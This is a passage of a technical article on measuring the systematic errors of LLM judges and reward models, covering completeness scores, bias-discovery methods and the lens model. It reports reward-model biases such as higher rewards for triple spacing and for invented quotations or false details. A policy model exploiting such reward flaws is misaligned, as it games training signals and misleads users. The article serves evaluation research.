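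One of their datasets contains 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated what sure sum they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that each answer would equal the lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.8. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, lowered the error to 67.4. That error is still large, but no prediction from the prizes and probabilities could get it much below 65.6, so the theory is 95% complete. Standard expected utility theory is 11% complete.

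Raw accuracy was also misleading when the researchers compared two sets of simple games. A model of how people play a game for the first time was wrong on 49% of moves in one set and 44% in the other. But the lowest achievable error was 41% in the first set and 34% in the second, and the model was about equally complete in both (68% and 67%). A list of biases may likewise seem to explain one judge's errors better than another's only because the first judge is more consistent.

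When a theory has low completeness, a simple rule can sometimes do much better. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up random sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Two published theories captured 10% and 14% of what was predictable, while a rule that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured 59%.

The best achievable error depends on what researchers record. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the lottery participants into three groups by their answers to other lotteries, the best achievable error fell from 65.6 to 55.5, although the two figures come from different selections of people and lotteries. Recording which evaluator gave each verdict could lower the best achievable error for a panel in the same way.

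Researchers should also say whether they fitted the strength of each bias to the errors under test or took it from an earlier audit. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes the completeness of a theory's best-fitting version from the completeness of the whole range of versions it allows, which can be lower. Strengths taken from an audit of other items will usually predict worse than fitted ones, which leaves more of the error for the flexible model to predict. A model can also fit well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, that checks how well the model fits synthetic data.

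### Which errors deserve attention

Even when the flexible model predicts errors better than the known-bias model, most of the errors that the known-bias model predicted worst may be noise, so reading them may reveal little. Suppose the known-bias model correctly gives each of 10,000 items a 5% chance of error. About 500 will be errors, and they will look like the model's worst failures even though there is nothing to learn from them.

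Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, recommend comparing the simple model with the flexible one instead of with the data. Let f be the true chance of some response, g the simple model's prediction and y the response itself. Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise

With enough training data, the flexible model's prediction estimates f without most of the noise. Large gaps between the two models' predictions therefore point to cases that the simple model should have predicted.

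Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Their simple model gave each kind of person or animal a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its prediction was furthest from the data for a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants apparently let four people die to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% made that choice. The data for the first dilemma were probably faulty, and the neural network had predicted 17%, in line with the similar dilemmas.

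The largest disagreements between the simple model and the network were more useful. The simple model often predicted that people would spare an animal crossing legally over a person crossing illegally, and people usually did the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, then looked for the next group of large disagreements. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. They estimated a ceiling of 80.4% from each dilemma's average response, but this is too high because they computed and tested it on the same data.

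The researchers then ran new experiments on three of the patterns. In one, people chose between saving a human and a dog, and they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. Testing a pattern on new data matters because a search through millions of decisions will also find patterns that are due to chance.

The network needed a lot of data, and on small subsets the simple model predicted better. So if a flexible model trained on a few hundred labelled errors predicts no better than one based on the known biases, that is only weak evidence that no undocumented pattern exists.

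### Predictable errors in one LLM judge

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) mapped the errors of GPT-5-mini on 594,690 steps from solutions to maths problems, all of which people had already labelled. The table gives GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate minus the human rate, in percentage points, for steps in the first, middle and last fifth of a solution.

| Type of step | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
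|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | −2.2 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | −1.0 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −12.9 | −27.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −15.1 | −30.2 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −13.8 | −34.4 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | −3.3 | −43.9 |

The judge grew stricter as a solution went on, although the share of sound steps stayed at about 90% to 92%. None of the seven documented biases covers this. The judge was also much harsher on steps longer than 200 characters. It accepted these 30 points less often than people did, compared with 7 to 10 points less often for shorter steps. A bias towards length would have had the opposite effect. Long steps tend to come late, so part of this gap is probably due to their position.

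These are average gaps, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues didn't estimate a noise floor or compare the map with a list of known biases. But the figures do show why the known-bias model and the flexible model both need the reference label. Of 1,000 held-out steps, 91.6% were sound, and the judge was right about 79.0% of all the steps. The reported rates imply that it rejected about 16% of the sound steps and accepted about 79% of the unsound ones. Knowing only the reference label would therefore cut the loss in predicting its errors from 0.74 to 0.64 bits. If only the flexible model had the label, it would appear to find new information just by learning the judge's confusion matrix.

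The researchers also told the judge how its verdicts differed from the human labels and asked it to grade again. Its accuracy rose to 85.7%, still below the 91.6% it would have scored by accepting every step. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The errors were predictable enough to correct the judge's strictness, but the correction barely improved its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. When the researchers replaced the judge's errors with random ones, which have no pattern to find, the procedure raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and sometimes lowered it.

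### Patterns that length and style don't explain

Three other 2026 studies found differences between judges and people that known biases didn't fully explain, but noise in the human ratings complicates each result.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight LLM judges compare responses by 55 models and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. They calculated each judge's error by subtracting each model's rating based on human votes. For every judge, this error rose with the model's strength, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.90. Judges rated weak models too low and strong models too high. Biases for position, length and the judge's own style were measurable, but didn't by themselves explain the trend.

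Kargi and Salinas traced most of it to how they had processed the verdicts. They had counted a judge's scores of 9 and 8 as a full win for the first response, just like scores of 8 and 2. When they replaced these wins with probabilities calibrated against human votes on other models, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and the trend largely disappeared.

The trend could arise even if a judge had the same taste as people but applied it more consistently. If people choose the stronger of two models' responses 70% of the time, the models are 147 Elo points apart in the human ratings. If the judge chooses the stronger model's responses 85% of the time, they are 301 points apart in the judge's ratings. The judge's errors would then be highly predictable from model strength, even without a hidden preference.

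The same problem affects a comparison of short stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). An ensemble of LLM judges favoured the story by a reasoning model, one trained to work through problems before answering, in 98.3% of 60 pairs, but seven human readers gave such models only 55.2% of their votes. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but they still preferred DeepSeek's reasoning model to its standard model in 19 of 20 pairs, although the two write sentences of similar length. Familiar wording probably doesn't explain the preference either, because the reasoning models' stories were harder for one of the judge models to predict.

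Something else about the stories must have influenced the judges, but it may not be a bias. The readers agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance, so a judge that consistently detected a small real advantage could also have produced a lopsided result. Readers gave the reasoning model only 42.9% of their votes in the DeepSeek pairs, which counts somewhat against this explanation. With so few pairs, though, the true figure could be above 50%.

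*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about their own behaviour with ratings of samples of their writing by people and three LLM judges. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to the user and engage with the task, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

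Length, formatting and enthusiasm (measured by exclamation marks) didn't explain the link between the judges and the self-descriptions, because the correlation rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for all three. The judges may share an idea of a good assistant that the rated models have also learned to describe. Contreras calls the evidence suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test without correction for the other traits, and 25 models are too few to rule out that all three sets of ratings reflect the same underlying trait. Contreras also didn't control for confident wording.

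### A known bias in the wrong form

A flexible model can predict errors better than a simpler model based on the known biases without revealing anything new. This probably happens most often because the simpler model includes the right features but combines them wrongly.

In an invented example, the wrong response is longer in half the pairs and, independently, more confidently worded in half. The evaluator errs 70% of the time when the wrong response is both longer and more confident, and 10% of the time otherwise. Both biases are on the list of known biases. An ordinary logistic regression adds their effects and predicts error rates of 3% with neither cue, 17% with one and 63% with both, for a loss of 0.615 bits. A flexible model that learns the true rates has a loss of 0.572 bits. The gap of 0.043 bits, 18% of everything predictable from the two features, arises because the regression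 omits the interaction between the two known biases, but it could be mistaken for an undocumented bias.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how evaluators combine scores for separate criteria, such as a hotel's cleanliness and location, into an overall rating. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, and prove that for some such evaluators the best linear model predicts as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. Models that add up a separate curve for each criterion, or that include interactions between criteria, can fail in the same way. A linear model can also get the relative importance of two criteria backwards if some combinations of scores are much more common than others in the sample. Ranking documented biases by their regression coefficients can produce the same error.

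The alternative method can fit any function that never decreases, but it penalizes departures from a straight line. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty by testing different values on data left out of the fit. On hotel ratings, this method cut the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, although the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. The assumption that the function never decreases won't suit every bias. For instance, GPT-5-mini was too lenient with early verification steps and too strict with late ones.

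An older check, Ramsey's RESET test, adds powers of the model's predictions to the regression. If they improve the fit, the linear form is wrong, but the test doesn't show which form is right. A simpler safeguard is to use the same flexible algorithm for both models and give one only the listed features. In the invented example, both models would then reach 0.572 bits, so the false discovery would disappear.

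### Weak measures of a known bias

The listed features may also be poor measures of the biases they stand for. Length is easy to count, but researchers often measure confident wording with a list of phrases or another model's labels. If such a measure captures half the variation in how confident responses sound, roughly half the effect of the bias remains in the errors. A flexible model that reads the text can then detect it, and researchers may report a known bias as new.

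A measure can even be negatively correlated with what it is meant to measure. Contreras measured how guarded a model was by counting phrases typical of refusals, but this count correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so Contreras did not interpret it. Before running the comparison, researchers should have people rate a sample for each feature and check that the automatic measure agrees with their ratings. If it doesn't, they can add several measures of the same bias to the simpler model.

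### Shared topics between training and test items

Suppose a dataset contains ten responses to each question, and the researchers split the responses at random. The flexible model can then learn that the evaluator usually errs on one question about tax law, and use this to predict its errors on other responses to the same question. This improves the held-out score but doesn't help the model predict errors on new questions. The known-bias model can't use the overlap, so the comparison unfairly favors the flexible model.

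The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim. Researchers who claim to have found a general bias need to hold out whole questions, and preferably whole topics. Murugaboopathy and colleagues kept all steps from the same problem together when they split the data for their statistical models. Fudenberg and colleagues let the same games appear in both sets because they wanted to know how predictable play was in those games.

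Related items also make the result look more certain than it is. If the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per item, then with 1,000 independent items, the invented lead of 0.090 bits is almost five times its standard error. In the regressions of Murugaboopathy and colleagues, accounting for steps that came from the same problem made the standard errors 3 to 3.5 times larger. If the standard error here were three times larger, the lead would be only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

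### Predictable mistakes in the reference

The flexible model can also learn the mistakes in the reference labels. If crowd-workers consistently mislabel sarcastic comments and the evaluator reads them correctly, the evaluator's apparent errors on sarcasm will be highly predictable, even with a clean split.

Random mistakes in the reference do less harm. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues flipped 10% of the human labels used to diagnose the judge, their feedback still improved accuracy, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.5. They warn that a consistent slant among the annotators would carry over into the diagnosis, and that their method can't detect it. They may have introduced a similar slant themselves by counting as unsound the steps that annotators had rated neutral rather than correct or incorrect. Some of the unsound steps that GPT-5-mini accepted may therefore have been harmless.

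The flexible model can help find such mistakes. Researchers can take the held-out items to which it assigned the highest probability of evaluator error, add a random sample of the others, and have new annotators label all of them without seeing the old labels. If the new labels agree with the evaluator much more often on the high-probability items than on the others, the flexible model has probably learned the weaknesses of the reference.

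## Finding and describing biases nobody listed

A flexible model can predict an evaluator's remaining errors without showing what causes them. To test a cause or correct for it, researchers need a description in words that they can use to make predictions about new items. Several methods now produce such descriptions automatically, though some of the biases they find are already known by other names.

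Suppose a flexible model has learned to predict when the invented evaluator of decimals will err, and a researcher reads the pairs where length doesn't explain the prediction. The evaluator might think 3.11 is larger than 3.8 because it reads the numbers as software versions, or because it thinks a number with more digits is larger. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by asking it which is larger, 3.8 or 3.05. An evaluator that reads versions correctly picks 3.8, because 8 is more than 5, while one that counts digits picks 3.05.

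### Features that describe how responses differ

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain the labels in a preference dataset without deciding in advance which features to measure. Their method has three steps.

The first step finds how paired responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract the numbers for response B from those for response A. The result describes the difference in a form that people can't read. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does.

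This step doesn't use the labels, so the features show only which preferences a dataset could reveal. For example, if both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values after correcting for the number of features tested.

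The third step relates each feature to the labels:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the effect of the feature when the responses are equally long. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

They applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the preferences they found, measured as the change in a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response.

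| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment, whose responses express diverse values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations on contested topics | Won't give a personal opinion | −14 |
| Reddit comments | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

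The features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. On average across the datasets, the features captured 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. This resembles a completeness score that uses the reward model in place of the best achievable predictor. But the 67% includes well-known preferences, such as those for lists and headings, so it is weak evidence of how much of an unexplained remainder the features could capture.

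Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down their reasons. According to an LLM judge, at least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### From a preference to an error

All of these findings are preferences, and a preference can be called an error only by comparison with some standard. Movva and colleagues had no answer key because they had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions. A Chatbot Arena user who votes against a refusal may be accurately reporting what they want. The vote is an error only under a different standard, such as a rule that models should refuse toxic requests.

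The researchers adopted that standard and reversed the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the best response to 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the relabelling, it scored 46.2%, with no clear change in its other abilities. The researchers had evidently used the feature to find many of the labels behind the low safety score. But the benchmark applies the same standard as the relabelling, so the improvement doesn't show that the voters misjudged what they wanted.

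The annotators' apparent dislike of sustainability shows how a description of a bias can mislead. About 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely cause. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A dislike of irrelevant material would also fit the labels, but in that case annotators shouldn't penalise a mention of sustainability when the prompt is about reducing household waste.

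To apply this method to errors, researchers could start from pairs with reference labels, subtract the right response's numbers from the wrong one's, and use the differences to predict whether the evaluator erred. They would also need to control for every documented bias, not only length.

### Asking a language model for rules

A simpler approach is to ask a language model why the evaluator made each choice. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for rules that would explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar rules, keep one from each group, and have a language model apply each rule to the whole dataset. They then rank the rules by the number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones, and the top rules form a short "constitution".

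One way to test a constitution is to give it to a language model and count how many unseen labels the model reproduces. In an experiment that reversed every label in a set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% with a constitution derived from 65 pairs. On the original labels, a constitution didn't help, because GPT-4o already agreed with people. The test therefore reveals little about a rule the model would have followed anyway.

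Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that the annotators may not have used any of them. The two explanations for the decimals also fit the same data equally well until someone tests them on 3.8 and 3.05.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from each. After controlling for length and for each other, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 rules. The rules tended to be general, and none reflected that Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals. But 21 of the rules helped predict the labels when the researchers put both sets into one regression, so each method finds things the other misses.

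### Searching for what a reward model wrongly rewards

Researchers can find only the features that a dataset's responses contain, but with a reward model they can write new responses and see how the score changes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) with Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward on average but makes an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the response.

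Their search runs separately on each of 20 topics:

1. Six language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers to one prompt and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for faults in answers the reward model actually liked.
2. A rewriting model, GPT-5-mini, adds each proposed feature to existing responses while changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare these counterfactual pairs.
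3. The researchers keep the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least. A language model writes four variations of each, and the comparison starts again. After four rounds of variations, the search has tried 320 candidates.
4. The survivors face new prompts and two more rewriting models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers also remove duplicates and features that don't seem undesirable to them.

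With thousands of candidates over the 20 topics, some would look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the last 17 candidates on prompts that the search had never used. For each candidate, they calculated one p-value per rewriting model and combined them as

p = 17 × 2 × p₂

where p₂ is the second smallest of the three. An effect has to appear with at least two rewriting models to pass, and the factor of 17 corrects for the number of candidates. They required p to be below 0.01 for both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike. Ten of the 17 candidates held up.

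The measured effect of a feature could depend on which model did the rewriting. Using long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.4 points in GPT-5-mini's rewrites, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 points in the two extra models' rewrites. The search had used only GPT-5-mini, so it had partly selected for that model's rewriting habits.

Two of the ten successes are weaker because only GPT-5-mini's rewrites both clearly raised the reward and clearly put off the judge. These two are encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence and describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. For each, one other model's rewrites clearly raised the reward, and a different model's clearly put off the judge. For each of the other eight successes, the rewrites of at least two models did both.

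### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The strangest finding is that the reward model often gives higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search found this by accident. One sampled response contained a typo, so a language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward, and the first variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward and led to triple spacing.

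On new prompts asking for political opinions, triple spacing raised the reward from Skywork-V2-8B by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 1.2 points corresponds to a 77% chance that the higher-scoring response wins. The judge chose the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

On questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model also favoured responses with a made-up quotation from a named official or organisation. In one example, a user asks whether a video game update lets PlayStation and PC players play together. The original response says that it can't verify this, and the rewritten one adds an invented denial from the game's developer.

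A description of a bias can pass every statistical test and still be too narrow. Quotations were only part of this pattern, and Wang and colleagues wrote a broader description that covered any specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points. The judge chose responses with these details 16% of the time.

To estimate how many biases the search misses, the researchers planted biases involving three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used one reward model in both roles, raised its score for responses with the feature in one role, lowered it in the other, and added random noise to both. The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when the feature appeared in a fair share of the responses but not in nearly all of them.

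This test covers only the initial proposals, with ten attempts per setting. The planted features are also among the best-known biases of reward models, so a language model might suggest them regardless of the scores. Triple spacing would be much harder to find this way, because it appeared in none of the ordinary responses and was found only through the variations. Five rounds of testing found more and stronger biases than one round with the same number of candidates, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

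### Checking an explanation in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer proposes features that made one response score higher than another. A second model then adds each feature to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one, and the reward model scores the results. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Training makes the explainer more likely to give the kinds of reasons that pass both checks.

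After this training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, which had no special training, the figure was 35% to 38%. But the trained explainers' reasons were enough to predict the reward model's preferred response in 82% to 92% of pairs. An explanation can therefore be enough to predict the preference and still name the wrong cause, although some of the failures may be due to clumsy edits.

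From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, going beyond the question, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such biases rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases.

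### Having other people name the pattern

A researcher who studies a model's predictions may see patterns that aren't there. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own ideas in an inkblot. To avoid this problem, they had strangers name the patterns.

Court judges in North Carolina decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. In a study of these decisions, a neural network that saw only a defendant's mug shot captured between a quarter and nearly half of what was predictable about them, depending on the measure. The network explained 3.3% of the variation in the decisions. Age, sex, race, skin tone and four traits from psychology, such as trustworthiness, together explained 1.6%, and people's guesses about the decisions explained 0.25% by themselves. Known influences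 explained little of the network's success, since controlling for all these factors and the guesses reduced its coefficient only from 0.70 to 0.62.

To find out what the network's predictions were based on, the researchers used a second network to alter realistic synthetic faces, raising or lowering the predicted chance of detention while otherwise changing each face as little as possible. They paid online participants to guess which face in each resulting pair had the higher prediction. With feedback, the participants' accuracy rose from little better than chance to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many independently named the same feature. A separate group rated real mug shots for that feature, and the ratings confirmed that it was related to the network's predictions.

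The first feature was how well-groomed the defendant looked. The researchers then made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a wide or heavy face. Judges released defendants more often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heaviness. The difference between violent and nonviolent charges was 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

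The researchers also tested the findings in an experiment, in which people playing the role of judge saw randomly altered faces and detained fewer of the well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants. The main results were similar in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside and didn't use until a journal had accepted the article.

Here too, whether the judges were making errors depends on the reference their decisions are compared with. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime. Among released defendants, the network's prediction was related to rearrest, but the relationship would have had to be almost twice as strong to justify the weight that judges gave to the face. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to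 make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore tentatively conclude that the judges were wrong.

The same procedure could work for text. A language model could edit responses to raise or lower the predicted chance that an evaluator errs, and people who don't know the list of biases could describe what changed. The procedure can reveal only patterns that people can put into words.

### A known bias under a new name

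A finding is new only if it explains something that the known biases don't. Of the six biases that He and colleagues report, padding repeats the known length bias, and assertive wording repeats the known bias for confident wording. They overlap partly because the training data included the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote for length, jargon, flattery and other known biases. The reward for precise statements of uncertainty is a better candidate for a new finding, since reward models usually penalise doubt.

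Researchers can test whether a new feature helps explain an evaluator's errors beyond the known biases by having people rate the feature on held-out items, adding the ratings to a model based on the known biases, and checking whether the model then predicts the errors better. The original model has to be flexible, or the new feature may only be making up for an interaction between known biases that the model left out.

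People may recognise a bias that nobody has listed. To avoid treating such a bias as new, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid participants to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, and included the guesses among the known influences. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. For LLM judges, researchers could pay people to guess which items the judge got wrong.

An edited response needs a matching control. Wang and colleagues report that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that suggest people who believe in conspiracy theories see a mental health professional, and that adding this suggestion raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points. But in some of their examples, the original response was only a short refusal such as "I can't help with that", so the suggestion made it several times longer. The reward model may simply give higher scores to longer refusals. Adding an equally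 long neutral sentence to the same responses would show how much of the effect is due to the suggestion itself.

### A bias that holds for one topic

The preference for triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20:

| Request | Effect of triple spacing on the reward |
|---|---|
| Affirm a conspiracy theory | +2.4 |
| Give an opinion on politics | +1.4 |
| Give medical advice | +1.1 |
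| Explain how to do an everyday task | +0.3 (not clearly above zero) |
| Solve a school maths problem | −1.4 |
| Fix Python code | −2.2 |
| Explain a scientific concept | −2.3 |
| Draft an email at work | −3.7 |

The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. It averaged only +0.07 points over all 20, so an audit that mixed the topics would have missed it. Describing the reward model as biased towards triple spaces would also be misleading, because it penalises them when the task is drafting an email.

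Human preferences also vary across datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on Anthropic-HH. Annotators can differ within a dataset too. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference.

Researchers should test a newly found bias by measuring it again on topics, and where possible annotators, that were not used to find it. They should report the effect for each topic as well as the average, and include any limits in the description of the bias. For example, "favours triple spaces when asked for a political opinion" is a narrower claim than "favours triple spaces", but it still describes an unlisted bias.

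### A bias of the judge doing the audit

Wang and colleagues call a feature undesirable if Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose the response without it. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and shares human values. That seems right for triple spaces and invented quotations, but it is less clear for some of the other findings. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the judge usually rejected responses that added steps for reporting the behaviour to the platform or the police. Some people would consider those steps helpful, and if they are, the judge is wrong to count them as undesirable.

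The search also can't find any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because a feature counts as a bias only if the judge disfavours it. For example, some LLM judges favoured flattery in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. If the search had used one of those judges, it would have rejected flattery as a candidate even if the reward model strongly favoured it.

To check for both problems, researchers should take a random sample of pairs and ask people who don't know which feature is being tested to choose between the two versions. The sample should include pairs for features that the search rejected because the judge liked them. A second LLM judge is cheaper, but judges from different companies often share errors, so its agreement is weaker evidence. If the items have checkable answers, researchers can skip the judge and test whether adding the feature to a wrong answer makes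 the evaluator err more often.

A bias that passes these tests belongs on the list. Researchers can then repeat the held-out comparison to see how much predictable error is left. For the decimal evaluator, adding version-like numbers to a list that contained only length would reduce the residual systematic error to zero.

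## Testing whether the remainder reflects knowledge of the right answer

A pattern in an evaluator's errors may be one more bias, or the evaluator may have noticed something that the listed features miss. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what they predict. Instead of using the item to predict the evaluator's error, they check whether the evaluator's verdict helps to predict the right answer once the listed features are known. In the notation of the error decomposition, they ask whether

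I(Y;V|X) > 0

where Y is the right answer, V is the verdict and X is the listed features. The features need a small change too. Earlier tests could record whether the wrong response was the longer one, but here that would give away the answer, so X has to compare the first response with the second.

### The lens model

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1950s with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person uses observable cues to judge something they can't observe, such as a patient's illness. In 1964, Ledyard Tucker put the model into the form researchers still use.

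The method fits two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the truth, Yₑ, and the other predicts the judgement, Yₛ. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover part:

Yₑ = Ŷₑ + εₑ

Yₛ = Ŷₛ + εₛ

If both Yₑ and Yₛ have a variance of 1, the correlation between them equals their covariance, which has four terms. Two of these pair a predicted part with a leftover part. They are zero, because the leftovers of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every cue. The other two terms give the lens model equation:

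achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Achievement is the correlation between the judgement and the truth.
- Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth. It is also the standard deviation of Ŷₑ.
- Rₛ measures how well the cues predict the judgement, and is the standard deviation of Ŷₛ.
- G is the correlation between the two predicted parts. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
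- C is the correlation between the two leftover parts.

The square roots are the standard deviations of the leftovers.

Suppose two judges both have Rₑ and Rₛ of 0.8 and G of 0.9. If C is 0 for the first judge, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. If C is 0.3 for the second, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108, and achievement rises to 0.684. Both judges use the cues in exactly the same way, so the extra accuracy comes from the part of the second judge's judgement that the cues don't explain. That part tends to be high when the truth is higher than the cues suggest, and Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, therefore call C the "unmodeled knowledge component". If C is negative, the unexplained part tends to be low when the truth is higher than the cues suggest, which an unlisted bias might cause.

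A positive C can have causes other than knowledge. The evaluator may use the listed cues nonlinearly, for example by reacting only when two of them occur together. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing both regressions with flexible models. C also rises if the people who supplied the reference share an unlisted bias with the evaluator. If both overrate humour, the leftover parts of their scores will agree even though neither reflects knowledge.

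### How much unmodelled knowledge do judges have?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The table gives averages, and the last column shows how well a regression that imitates the judge would do in the judge's place.

| | Rₑ | Rₛ | G | C | Judge's achievement | Imitation's achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
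| All tasks | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Judges received the cues' values | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Judges had to work out the cues | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

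The overall average of 0.05 probably understates what judges know in practice. Many of the tasks were laboratory experiments in which the researchers generated the right answers from the cues, so no other information could help the judges. When a paper on such an experiment didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. C was higher for experts, and for judges who had to work out the cues themselves and so could notice things the researchers hadn't recorded. An evaluator that reads two whole responses is closer to these judges than to someone who receives a row of numbers.

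But with the experts' average Rₑ and Rₛ, even an expert's C of 0.17 contributes only about 0.06 to a total achievement of 0.49.

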